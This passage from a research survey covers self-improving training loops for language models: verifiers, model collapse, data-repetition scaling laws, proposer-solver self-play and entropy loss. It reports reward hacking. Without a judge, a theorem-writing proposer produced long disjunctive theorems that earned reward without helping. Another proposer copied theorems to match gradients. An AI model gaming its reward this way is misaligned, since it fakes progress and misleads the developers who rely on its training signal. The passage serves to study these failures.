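A second test used a language model with 135 million weights to write short news summaries. The verifier kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, and the model was retrained on these for 15 rounds. Its score rose and then levelled off. Without the verifier, the score fluctuated around its starting level but did not collapse. The verifier relied on a human summary for every article, so the experiment shows what an excellent verifier can do, but not how to train without human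 data.

A verifier can be too strict even when it measures every error exactly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies such a verifier, which accepts answers within a distance δ of the truth. Lowering δ makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When training updates only some of the parameters, as many fine-tuning methods do to save resources, lowering δ first reduces the model's error and then increases it.

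Sheen and Zhou also found that some randomness in the generated answers helps. If the model always gives its best guess, a strict verifier mainly accepts answers the model already gets right, and training on those changes little. With more varied answers, the verifier can pick out some that are better than usual, but too much variation raises the error again. When training updates all the parameters and δ is small compared with the variation, each round shrinks what remains of the initial error by a roughly constant factor. This is better than Yi and colleagues' result for a biased verifier because Sheen and Zhou's verifier is centred on the truth.

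### Restarting or carrying the weights forward

Each round of training can start from the original model, as in STaR, or from the previous round's weights. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two over 50 rounds using OPT-125M, a small language model. In every round, the latest model wrote continuations of 1,000 short passages of technical documentation, and the next model trained only on those continuations.

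To measure variety, they collected each model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and used a separate network to turn each answer into a vector of 384 numbers. The vectors form the columns of a matrix M, and the measure is

log det(MMᵀ),

which falls as the answers become more alike. In practice, they estimated it from a sample of answers and added a small constant to keep it finite.

On the more sensitive of the two estimates, the measure fell by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 with carried weights. If these falls were spread evenly over the 384 dimensions, each dimension would lose about a third of its variance with restarts and about 98% with carried weights. The decline with carried weights sped up after about 20 rounds.

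The second estimate, an upper bound that allows for the worst case in the unsampled answers, gives the opposite result. It fell by 142 with restarts but by only 2 with carried weights. Gu and colleagues interpret the disagreement between the estimates as a sign of early collapse, and say the upper bound can hide a loss of variety. That explanation is less convincing because the bound fell so clearly with restarts, the milder case. A simple count of repeated phrases supports the first estimate, since repetition grew much more with carried weights.

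The experiment used one small model and no human text after the start, and it measured variety rather than skill. It suggests that restarting limits the damage from unfiltered data, but it doesn't show which method would improve a model more when the data is good. Restarting discards the previous round's weights, so any progress carries over only through the training data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines restarts with accumulation by training each new model from the same base on all the verified examples collected so far. Because the dataset keeps growing, each round takes more compute than the one before.

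### How much human text there is

New human text avoids these problems, but the supply is finite. Villalobos and colleagues, cited by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, estimated in 2024 that the limit on dataset size is roughly one quadrillion (a million billion) tokens. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The estimated limit is about 67 times the size of Llama 3's dataset.

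The date at which developers would reach that limit depends on how fast their datasets grow. Growing from 15 trillion tokens to one quadrillion takes about six doublings. If datasets doubled every year after Llama 3's release in 2024, they would use up the stock around 2030, and if they grew tenfold every two years, they would do so around 2028. These dates are simple extrapolations, and the usable stock is probably smaller because developers throw out duplicates and low-quality pages.

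A total is also a poor guide to how much data exists on a particular subject. Developers may use everything available in a rare language or a specialised field long before ordinary web pages become scarce. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies this situation, in which one part of the training mixture is scarce and another is effectively unlimited.

### Getting more out of the same text

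The usual starting point for planning a training run is the Chinchilla scaling law, which *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes as

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

L is the model's prediction error on new text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more data shrinks the third. Developers with a fixed stock of U different tokens can increase D by training on them several times. Each pass is called an epoch, so D = U × epochs. But the formula overstates the benefit of repetition, because a token's tenth appearance adds as much to D as its first but is less useful.

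The best-known correction comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* summarises the study as finding that repeating data for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as using new data, that worthwhile gains continue to about 16 epochs, and that gains end at around 40. Four epochs would make the stock of text last through two more doublings of dataset size, or two years if datasets doubled annually.

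*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens and found that too many epochs made them worse, because they began to overfit. The 2023 formula can't predict this, because it assumes that repeated data eventually stops helping but never does harm. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such cases, but left most of them out when fitting their formula.

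The four-epoch rule may also apply to only a narrow range of models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) estimates that it holds only for models of around three billion weights that train on about as much data as the Chinchilla law recommends. The best number of epochs falls as models get larger or train on more tokens per weight. If this is right, repetition helps least in the largest training runs, which need the most data. However, the estimates for large models are extrapolations.

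*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) added a term for the harm from overfitting. The resulting formula implies that, past a certain number of epochs, extra compute is better spent on a larger model than on more repetition. The paper also tested weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and makes it harder for a model to memorise its data. A setting about ten times stronger than usual reduced the overfitting coefficient by about 70%, so repetition did much less harm. The 70% does not measure how much better the models became.

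Compute can also turn existing text into new training material, for example by paraphrasing it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* counts each token of repeated text, paraphrased text or other models' output as equivalent to some amount of fresh text. As compute grows, the error approaches a floor that depends on the original text, and further training of any kind can't lower that floor. A loop with a proof checker or a compiler can get past such a floor, but only while it has new problems to attempt.

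## Generating new tasks of the right difficulty

A model learns less from a set of problems as it gets better at solving them, even when a program can check every answer perfectly. Some developers therefore have the model write new problems, which have to be solvable, hard enough to learn from, and related to something worth learning.

### When a task has nothing left to teach

Many loops use group-based reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at the same task. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, give the usual formula for the advantage of attempt i:

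Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the update learns nothing from the task.

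Suppose the model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that eight attempts give a mixed result is

P(mixed) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

If the model attempts a task eight times with success probability p, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is 99% at p = 0.5 and 57% at p = 0.1 or 0.9, but under 8% at p = 0.01 or 0.99. The loop needs about eight attempts for each mixed group at p = 0.5, and more than 100 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Increasing the group size to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group at p = 0.01 to 47%, but each group takes eight times as much compute, so the loop still needs more than 100 attempts for each mixed group.

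Training tasks become less useful as the model learns from them. A problem that the model solves half the time is close to ideal, but it becomes nearly useless once the model has practiced enough to solve it almost every time. Problems that the model almost never solves remain too hard to learn from unless it first improves by practicing easier ones.

### How a proposer learns to set tasks

In proposer-solver self-play, one model role writes tasks and another attempts them. In each round, the proposer writes a batch, and software discards tasks that are malformed or clearly too easy or too hard. The solver attempts each remaining task several times, and an evaluator scores the attempts. The solver trains on those scores, while the proposer trains on a reward that depends on how well the solver did. As the solver improves, this reward should push the proposer towards harder tasks.

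Chen and colleagues describe two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, that start from a base model and use no human-written tasks. Absolute Zero builds its tasks from Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find a suitable input, or write the program itself, and software runs the code to check the answer. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward, as *CompassPlay* (2026) gives it, is

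r = 1 − s, if 0 < s < 1.

Tasks that the solver always or never solves don't earn this reward. With eight attempts, the average reward for a task with true success probability p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which peaks at about p = 0.26. Absolute Zero therefore favours tasks that the solver usually fails.

R-Zero sets questions whose answers no program checks, so it labels them by majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, set out the proposer's reward as

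r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. Here p̂ is the share of attempts that agree with the majority answer. The reward is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0.2 when nine in ten do. R-Zero then trains the solver only on questions with p̂ near one half.

But p̂ measures how often the answers agree, not how often they are correct, so a badly worded question that splits the answers evenly gets the same reward as a hard but fair one. The reward also steers the proposer towards questions with close votes, where the majority answer is least likely to be right.

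*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* uses a simpler reward for the proposer, the negative of the solver's average score. A separate reward model scores the answers, so the loop can cover ordinary instructions as well as problems with one right answer. The proposer's reward is then highest for requests that nobody can carry out. After 500 training iterations, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

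In some runs, the exchange degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. In response, the researchers had a frozen copy of the original model rate the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale and added this rating to both roles' rewards.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the three-billion-weight Llama model trained by self-play won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9%. Without training, the expected figure is about 33%, because the original model wins, loses and ties against itself equally often. Self-play therefore made up almost entirely for the missing instructions, but it still relied on a reward model trained elsewhere.

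### Early gains and later declines

*CompassPlay* reran Absolute Zero with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and average accuracy on three coding benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 56.9%. On five mathematics benchmarks it rose from 40.5% to 47.7%, although all the training tasks were code. The paper also trained the solver alone, on tasks from the same model but with no reward for proposing good ones, and reached 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on mathematics. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on self-written tasks. Teaching the proposer to aim for a certain difficulty added about two points on coding and nothing on mathematics, and the two points are uncertain because the solver-only figures come from a single run.

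Wang and colleagues compared both systems on Qwen3-4B-Base. Absolute Zero raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 46.5%, and R-Zero raised it to 48.9%. They then ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested the solver on 500 held-out problems from MATH.

| Round | Correct on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
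| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By round 15, the solver had lost a third of its peak accuracy. It also failed all eight attempts at many problems that the round-4 solver sometimes solved, so this was more than a loss of consistency.

Wrong labels are one likely cause. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) tested a similar loop, in which the proposer explored freely and majority votes over 12 answers supplied the labels. On 200 of the proposer's questions, the votes matched human-verified answers 83% of the time in the first round and 65% in the fifth. The solver's average mathematics score peaked at 69.5% in round 3 and fell to 68.0% by round 7.

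The questions also changed between rounds, and harder questions make votes less reliable even if the solver hasn't deteriorated. But a second solver, trained on questions guided by a memory of diagnosed weaknesses, labelled 72% of the same round-5 questions correctly, so at least part of the drop came from how the first solver had been trained. The memory delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Scores with the memory peaked at 72.3% in round 5 and fell to 71.4% by round 7.

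*Survive or Collapse* (2026) traces the main weakness to an earlier step, the gate that decides which proposed tasks enter training. In its experiments, the gate mattered more for stability than the reward did. Giving the proposer access to true answers sped up collapse if the solver still trained on agreement among its own answers. The proposer then supplied clean, well-formed tasks, and the solver came to agree with itself on wrong answers fastest when it trained on these.

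### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues avoided faulty labels by working in Lean 4, a formal language in which a compiler checks every step of a proof. They aimed to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. Earlier filtering had removed problems that other provers solved easily and many that were false. The proposer, called the Conjecturer, and the solver both started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. A third copy, the Guide, judged the proposed problems.

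Each round goes as follows:

1. For every target problem that the solver has never solved, the Conjecturer reads the problem and writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and the compiler checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half its attempts.
4. The Conjecturer trains on the product of a difficulty reward and the Guide's score.

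The difficulty reward is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, but it is zero if no attempt succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide rates each theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant premises (0 or 1). Its score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Take a theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises. The Guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the difficulty reward is 0.75, and the product is 4.5. (The software then rescales the rewards within each batch.) An equally difficult theorem with a tangled conclusion earns nothing.

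The researchers ran this loop for more than 200 rounds, generating over six billion tokens. Self-Guided Self-Play outperformed the best of three methods that trained only on the target problems throughout the run. The researchers also fitted a saturating curve to the share of targets solved at least once. The estimated ceiling for self-play was 7% above that of reinforcement learning alone, and self-play passed the lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

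Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 target problems unsolved after four million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of these, though it took eight million attempts. This comparison overstates the difference because the researchers chose problems that the reinforcement learning run had failed to solve, and a second such run might have solved a few by luck. Self-play's lead on the full set of problems is better evidence.

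After about 200 rounds, the loop had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model nearly 100 times larger, solved in four attempts per problem. But by then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. The result shows that a small model with enough compute can work through a fixed list of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at proving new theorems.

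Some evidence suggests that the proposed theorems served as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets the loop solved, the related theorems became suitable for training more often as the loop got closer to a solution. This would also happen if the solver were improving at everything, so the tests that removed one part of the system are more informative.

### What happens without the safeguards

Without the Guide's score, the Conjecturer eventually learned to write long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the target problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. This is reward hacking, because the theorems were hard enough to earn the difficulty reward but did little to help with the targets. The solver had more usable training problems than before but solved fewer targets.

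The damage was modest over this run. The fitted ceiling was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. However, the theorems did not deteriorate badly until around four million attempts, so a longer run might show a larger difference.

Relevance to the targets mattered much more. In another version, the Conjecturer didn't see the target problems and had no Guide. It produced plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but they were unrelated to the problems the solver needed to solve, and the loop did no better than reinforcement learning alone.

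Freezing the Conjecturer prevents it from learning to exploit its reward, but also from adapting to the solver. The number of usable problems fell as the solver mastered the kinds of theorem the Conjecturer tended to write. This version still beat reinforcement learning alone, but it did worse than a trained Conjecturer without a Guide. Bailey and colleagues note that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses a fixed model to write practice problems.

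The solver can also cause this failure. When the researchers trained it with CISPO, a group-based method, its outputs narrowed until it gave nearly the same proof every time (entropy collapse). Its success rate on most problems then became either 0 or 1. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from, and the final result was essentially the same as training with CISPO on the targets alone.

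The Guide also contains human feedback. The researchers read the problems from a long test run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found, so the Guide catches the tricks that people noticed in that run. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will require a Guide that learns during training, which would bring back the risks of a judge that changes along with the model.

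### Rewarding tasks for their effect on learning

A solver can learn very different things from two tasks with the same success rate. The most direct way to compare the tasks is to train a copy of the solver on each and then test the copies, but this takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* ran its own version of SOAR, a method of this kind. Each step required 16 short training runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). *CompassPlay*'s own method estimates the effect of a task without training a copy.

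They start with a few reference problems that represent the skill they want. Let L_ref be the solver's error on the reference solutions, θ its weights, and g the gradient of its error on a proposed task. A small training step of size η on the task would reduce the reference error by

L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η · (g · g_ref),

where g_ref is the gradient of the reference error. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between g and g_ref. It is close to 1 if practice on the task would move the weights in the same direction as practice on the reference problems, and negative if it would move them the opposite way. A large gradient can't raise the reward by its size alone.

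For coding self-play, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over the last quarter of training, accuracy averaged 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, 1.5 and 2.7 points higher than with Absolute Zero's reward. Computing the gradients increased the run's compute by about a third. At equal GPU-hours, near the end of the Absolute Zero run, the advantage was 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. The method performed slightly worse at some earlier points, so any benefit appears late.

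The researchers also tried the method on Bailey and colleagues' Lean problems. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. The reward compared the gradients of the two proofs. The easiest way to match a theorem's gradient is to repeat the theorem, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed reduced copying to below 0.5%.

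With this correction, *CompassPlay* needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to solve as many target problems as a simple difficulty reward did in 150 iterations. After the full 150 iterations, however, it had solved only slightly more problems (2,031 versus 2,010), based on one run of each method.

### Measuring how much is new in each round

Wang and colleagues suggest watching the training data for signs that a loop is running out of things to learn. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's. The learnable information gain of round t is

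Cₜ = ℓ(Dₜ) − ℓ(Dₜ₋₁),

where Dₜ is the data from round t, and ℓ is the small model's average prediction error per token after training on Dₜ₋₁. If the small model fits the earlier data perfectly, this equals

Cₜ = KL(Dₜ ‖ Dₜ₋₁) + H(Dₜ) − H(Dₜ₋₁).

The KL term measures how much the new data differs from the old, and the entropies H measure how varied each round's data is. A value near zero means the new questions and answers look much like the previous ones.

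In the 15-round R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds of low gain, without using held-out answers, raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. This was within a percentage point of the best checkpoint in each run.

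The researchers also used the measure to give unfamiliar questions and answers more weight in training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the stopping rule alone added 2.3 points to the average mathematics score, and the weighting alone added 1.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the decline rather than prolonging the improvement.

A high gain does not guarantee progress. The small model would also predict gibberish poorly, and the unguided Conjecturer's convoluted theorems might have looked new for many rounds. The measure can show that a loop has begun to repeat itself, but telling useful novelty from noise still requires an external check.

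### Bringing in outside material

Once the gain has run out, new information has to come from another source. At that point, Wang and colleagues added outside problems chosen to resemble those the solver had got wrong, and gained another 2.1 points.

Outside material can also shape what the proposer writes from the start. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* compared sets of 1,000 generated requests using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4's requests scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5's scored 11.1. Prompting with a whole dataset of human-written instructions raised the score to 29.1, above the 20.0 of the instructions themselves. Requests expanded from one or a few examples stayed closer to the originals. The comparison didn't test whether training on the generated requests produces a better model.

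In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) tested a small loop in which Qwen3-4B read sections of the manual for the programming language Lua, wrote short programs, and predicted each program's output four times. Programs with at least one wrong prediction joined a training pool, with their true output supplied by the Lua interpreter. Each round started again from the original model and trained it on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100.

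The interpreter supplies the answer instead of a score, so the model can learn from a program it gets wrong every time, and mixed results aren't required. If the model predicts a program's output correctly with probability p, the program enters the pool with probability 1 − p⁴, which is 94% at p = 0.5 and 34% at p = 0.9.

On a new exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy across four repetitions was 8.3% before training and 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% after the three successive rounds. A single training run on 2,100 programs, all written and selected at once by the original model, reached 14.6% and used less training compute. The difference of 2.1 points has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so it is unclear whether having the improved model choose the next tasks helps. Most of the gain came from having more checked examples, much as most of Absolute Zero's gain came without training the proposer.

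Three earlier versions of the experiment had failed to meet the criteria Schröder set in advance, and the same kind of loop brought no measurable gain on larger programming tasks. The original model could also answer at least 47.3% of the exam correctly when allowed to reason first. The loop taught it to give some of those answers directly, with much less computation per answer, but there is no evidence that it learned to solve programs that the original model could not.

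### Whether self-play has a limit

Bailey and colleagues write that, in principle, "nothing bounds" what self-play can learn. *Language Self-Play* reports that, with the quality score in place, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely". The second claim does not imply indefinite improvement, because a run can remain stable without the model getting any better.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which growth would never stop. They picture all theorems as points in an infinite network, with a link between two theorems if every prover of a given type would have nearly the same chance of proving each. The proposer moves along the links from known theorems to their neighbours. Let A be any finite set of theorems. The network is well connected if some constant κ satisfies

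κ · (number of links leading out of A) ≥ (total number of links at the theorems in A).

A fixed share of the links from the prover's knowledge leads to something new, however much the prover knows. Chen and Li prove that under this condition, and with assumptions about how well provers generalise from training, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The condition holds for an endlessly branching tree but fails for a square grid, where a large block has far more points inside it than along its edge. Nobody has shown whether real mathematics is more like the tree or the grid. The proof also assumes that training keeps working equally well as the prover's knowledge grows, which is a strong assumption for a network with a fixed number of weights. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that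 lasting progress requires increasing the model's capacity and actively seeking out new information.

An endlessly growing set of theorems would not necessarily be valuable. A prover could keep proving sums with larger and larger numbers, and Chen and Li acknowledge that its knowledge might consist largely of such closely related results. They therefore also propose rewarding variety.

The longest experiment here points to a limit, at least for one model and one set of problems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 67.1%, which implies that about a third of the targets would remain unsolved however long the loop ran. Some of those may be impossible to prove, since the filter removed only problems that another model had judged unsolvable. The ceiling is also an extrapolation, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. A larger model or a Guide that learns might raise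 it further, but Bailey and colleagues tested neither.

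## Loss of variety and earlier skills under repeated updates

In one of Bailey and colleagues' runs, the solver ended up writing nearly the same proof every time, even though a compiler checked each one. Correct rewards keep a model from learning wrong answers, but each update also changes weights it uses for other things. Over many updates, the model can lose alternative solutions to the problems it practises, as well as skills on other tasks.

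### How correct rewards narrow a model's answers

Suppose a model tries a common correct method on a problem 60% of the time, a rare correct method 10% of the time and a wrong method the other 30%. The average reward is 0.7, so each correct method has an advantage of 0.3 and the wrong one −0.7.

The model turns a score for each method, called a logit, into a probability. Under the basic policy-gradient algorithm, from which most reinforcement learning for language models descends, an average update of size η changes the logit of method a by

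Δz(a) = η · π(a) · A(a),

where π(a) is the method's probability and A(a) is its advantage. The factor π(a) is there because the model samples common methods more often and so reinforces them more often. With η = 1, the logit rises by 0.18 for the common correct method and by 0.03 for the rare one. The new probabilities are 67% for the common method, 23% for the wrong one and 9.7% for the rare correct one. The rare method has become slightly less likely, although it earned the full reward every time.

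The entropy (using natural logarithms) falls from 0.90 to 0.83. For a small update, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the general rule

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), π(a) · A(a) ).

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when a model's more probable answers also tend to earn above-average rewards, which is normal for a model that is fairly good at a task. Reinforcing a rare answer raises entropy. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance during training of Qwen2.5-7B and found that it stayed positive throughout and was higher on easier problems. The rule treats every answer's logit as separately adjustable, which isn't true of a real network, but the measured changes in entropy followed the covariance closely.

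*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which training without a KL penalty eventually leaves only the correct method that was most likely at the start. With even a tiny penalty, the surviving correct methods keep their original proportions once training has converged.

### The relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, without trying to preserve entropy. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 steps accounted for about 94% of the loss and 93% of the gain, so the last two thirds of training added little accuracy.

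They found that one curve fitted the results of each run:

R = −a · e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants for a given model and training set. At zero entropy, e^H equals 1, so accuracy can't exceed b − a. If a = 0.10 and b = 0.60, for example, accuracy is 40% at an entropy of 0.70 and 49% at 0.10, and the ceiling is 50%. By the time entropy has fallen to 0.10, the model has made about nine tenths of the possible gain.

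Using the curve and data from only the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues forecast accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three reinforcement learning algorithms followed the same curve.

The fitted curve is weaker evidence that lost entropy causes the stall. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a curve could connect them even if something else limited accuracy. Cui and colleagues report no relationship between entropy level and accuracy when they controlled entropy directly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, but the seven-billion-weight model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500. *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization* (2025) found that performance rose and then fell as entropy increased. The ceiling b − a is better read as a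 forecast for one training set and an unmodified algorithm than as a limit on the model.

### Higher pass@1 with lower pass@256

If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the original model should match the trained one given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

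They also followed one run over time. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. A made-up example with ten problems shows how this can happen.

| | Success rate on five easier problems | Success rate on five harder problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 85% | 0.1% | 43% | 61% |

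A model with a 2% success rate on a problem has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶). At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 23%. These harder problems contribute so little to pass@1 that losing them hardly changes it. In Yue and colleagues' results, training likewise increased both the number of problems that a model nearly always solved and the number that it never solved.

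With 256 attempts, a model could guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Code tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

Loss of entropy explains only part of the difference. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the original's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Making each token more random doesn't restore a whole approach that training has made unlikely.

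A model trained on worked solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its original version at every number of attempts, so the original model could learn more when given outside information. A loop running on the strongest available model has no stronger model to learn from.

### Cases in which coverage grows

Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training broadened coverage. In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that training broadened coverage in some cases and narrowed it in others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had found, a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from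 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 on this task also rose, though its pass@1 fell.

Large gains in coverage tend to appear on problems the original model rarely solves, and they don't necessarily mean that the model has learned a new skill. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 0.1% increases the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts from 10% to 64%, and this could come entirely from using a known method more often. Similarly, a fall in pass@1024 may mean that a method has become rare rather than disappeared. *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization* reports beating the original model at pass@1024 by controlling entropy and presents this as evidence of real exploration, but more frequent use of known methods could also explain the result.

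For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues compared the methods used in 16 answers from the original model and 16 from the trained model. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that the original model never used in its answers to the same question. On one coding question, the original model compared pairs of positions directly every time, while the trained model used binary search, a much faster method, in 11 of 16 answers.

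Sixteen answers are too few to show that a method was new, because a method that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time. The comparison does show that training can make a rare or unseen method common while reducing the total number of methods in use. For a developer, this can be as useful as a new ability, because running 1,000 attempts is expensive. But a loop that has to keep improving may need the methods that became rarer to solve later problems.

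### How practice on one task affects others

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill through training on something else. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics always improved models' mathematics scores, but its effect on other subjects varied. After the Qwen and Gemma models trained on the same problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many of the other tests.

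Their simplified model explains how correct rewards can cause this. Suppose training changes the probability of method z on a training problem from p(z) to p′(z). On another problem, its probability changes from q(z) to

q′(z) ∝ q(z) · [p′(z) / p(z)]^c,

where c measures how similar the two problems look to the network. With several training problems, there is one such factor for each.

Suppose a model uses method A on 80% of attempts and method B on 20%, for both problems. Only A solves the first problem, and training on that problem raises the model's use of A there to 99%. If c = 0.5, the ratio of A to B on the other problem rises from 4 to about 20, so B falls from 20% to about 5%. If the other problem also needs A, training has helped. If it needs B, the model is now only about a quarter as likely to choose the right method, even though every reward it received was correct. The harder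 problems in the ten-problem example could have declined for the same reason. The formula relies on strong assumptions, such as training problems having no features in common, but it accounts for both improvement and forgetting.

Fine-tuning on another model's solutions caused more forgetting. Cheng and colleagues trained both models on 40,000 correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model got worse on many and improved on some. In their analysis, reinforcement learning strengthens every correct method the model already uses, but fine-tuning strengthens only the methods in the examples. Gemma's usual methods were probably less similar to Qwen3-32B's, which may explain why it got worse on more tests. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers avoids this mismatch, but it can still fail to strengthen methods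 that are rare in the model's samples.

### Removing noise at first, then losing signal

Repeated training can also erase knowledge even when the labels contain no new errors. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) show this in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* for linear regression with more parameters than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. In each later round, the latest model labels newly drawn inputs, and a new model learns from those labels alone.

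Because there are too few examples to determine every number, each new model copies only part of the previous one. The lost part contains both noise and real signal. If the signal lies in a direction along which the inputs vary strongly, it survives for longer than the noise, and the first few rounds help. Let s be the strength of variation in that direction (compared with 1 in all others), r the size of the signal, and τ the number of features per example minus one. The error from lost signal after t rounds is

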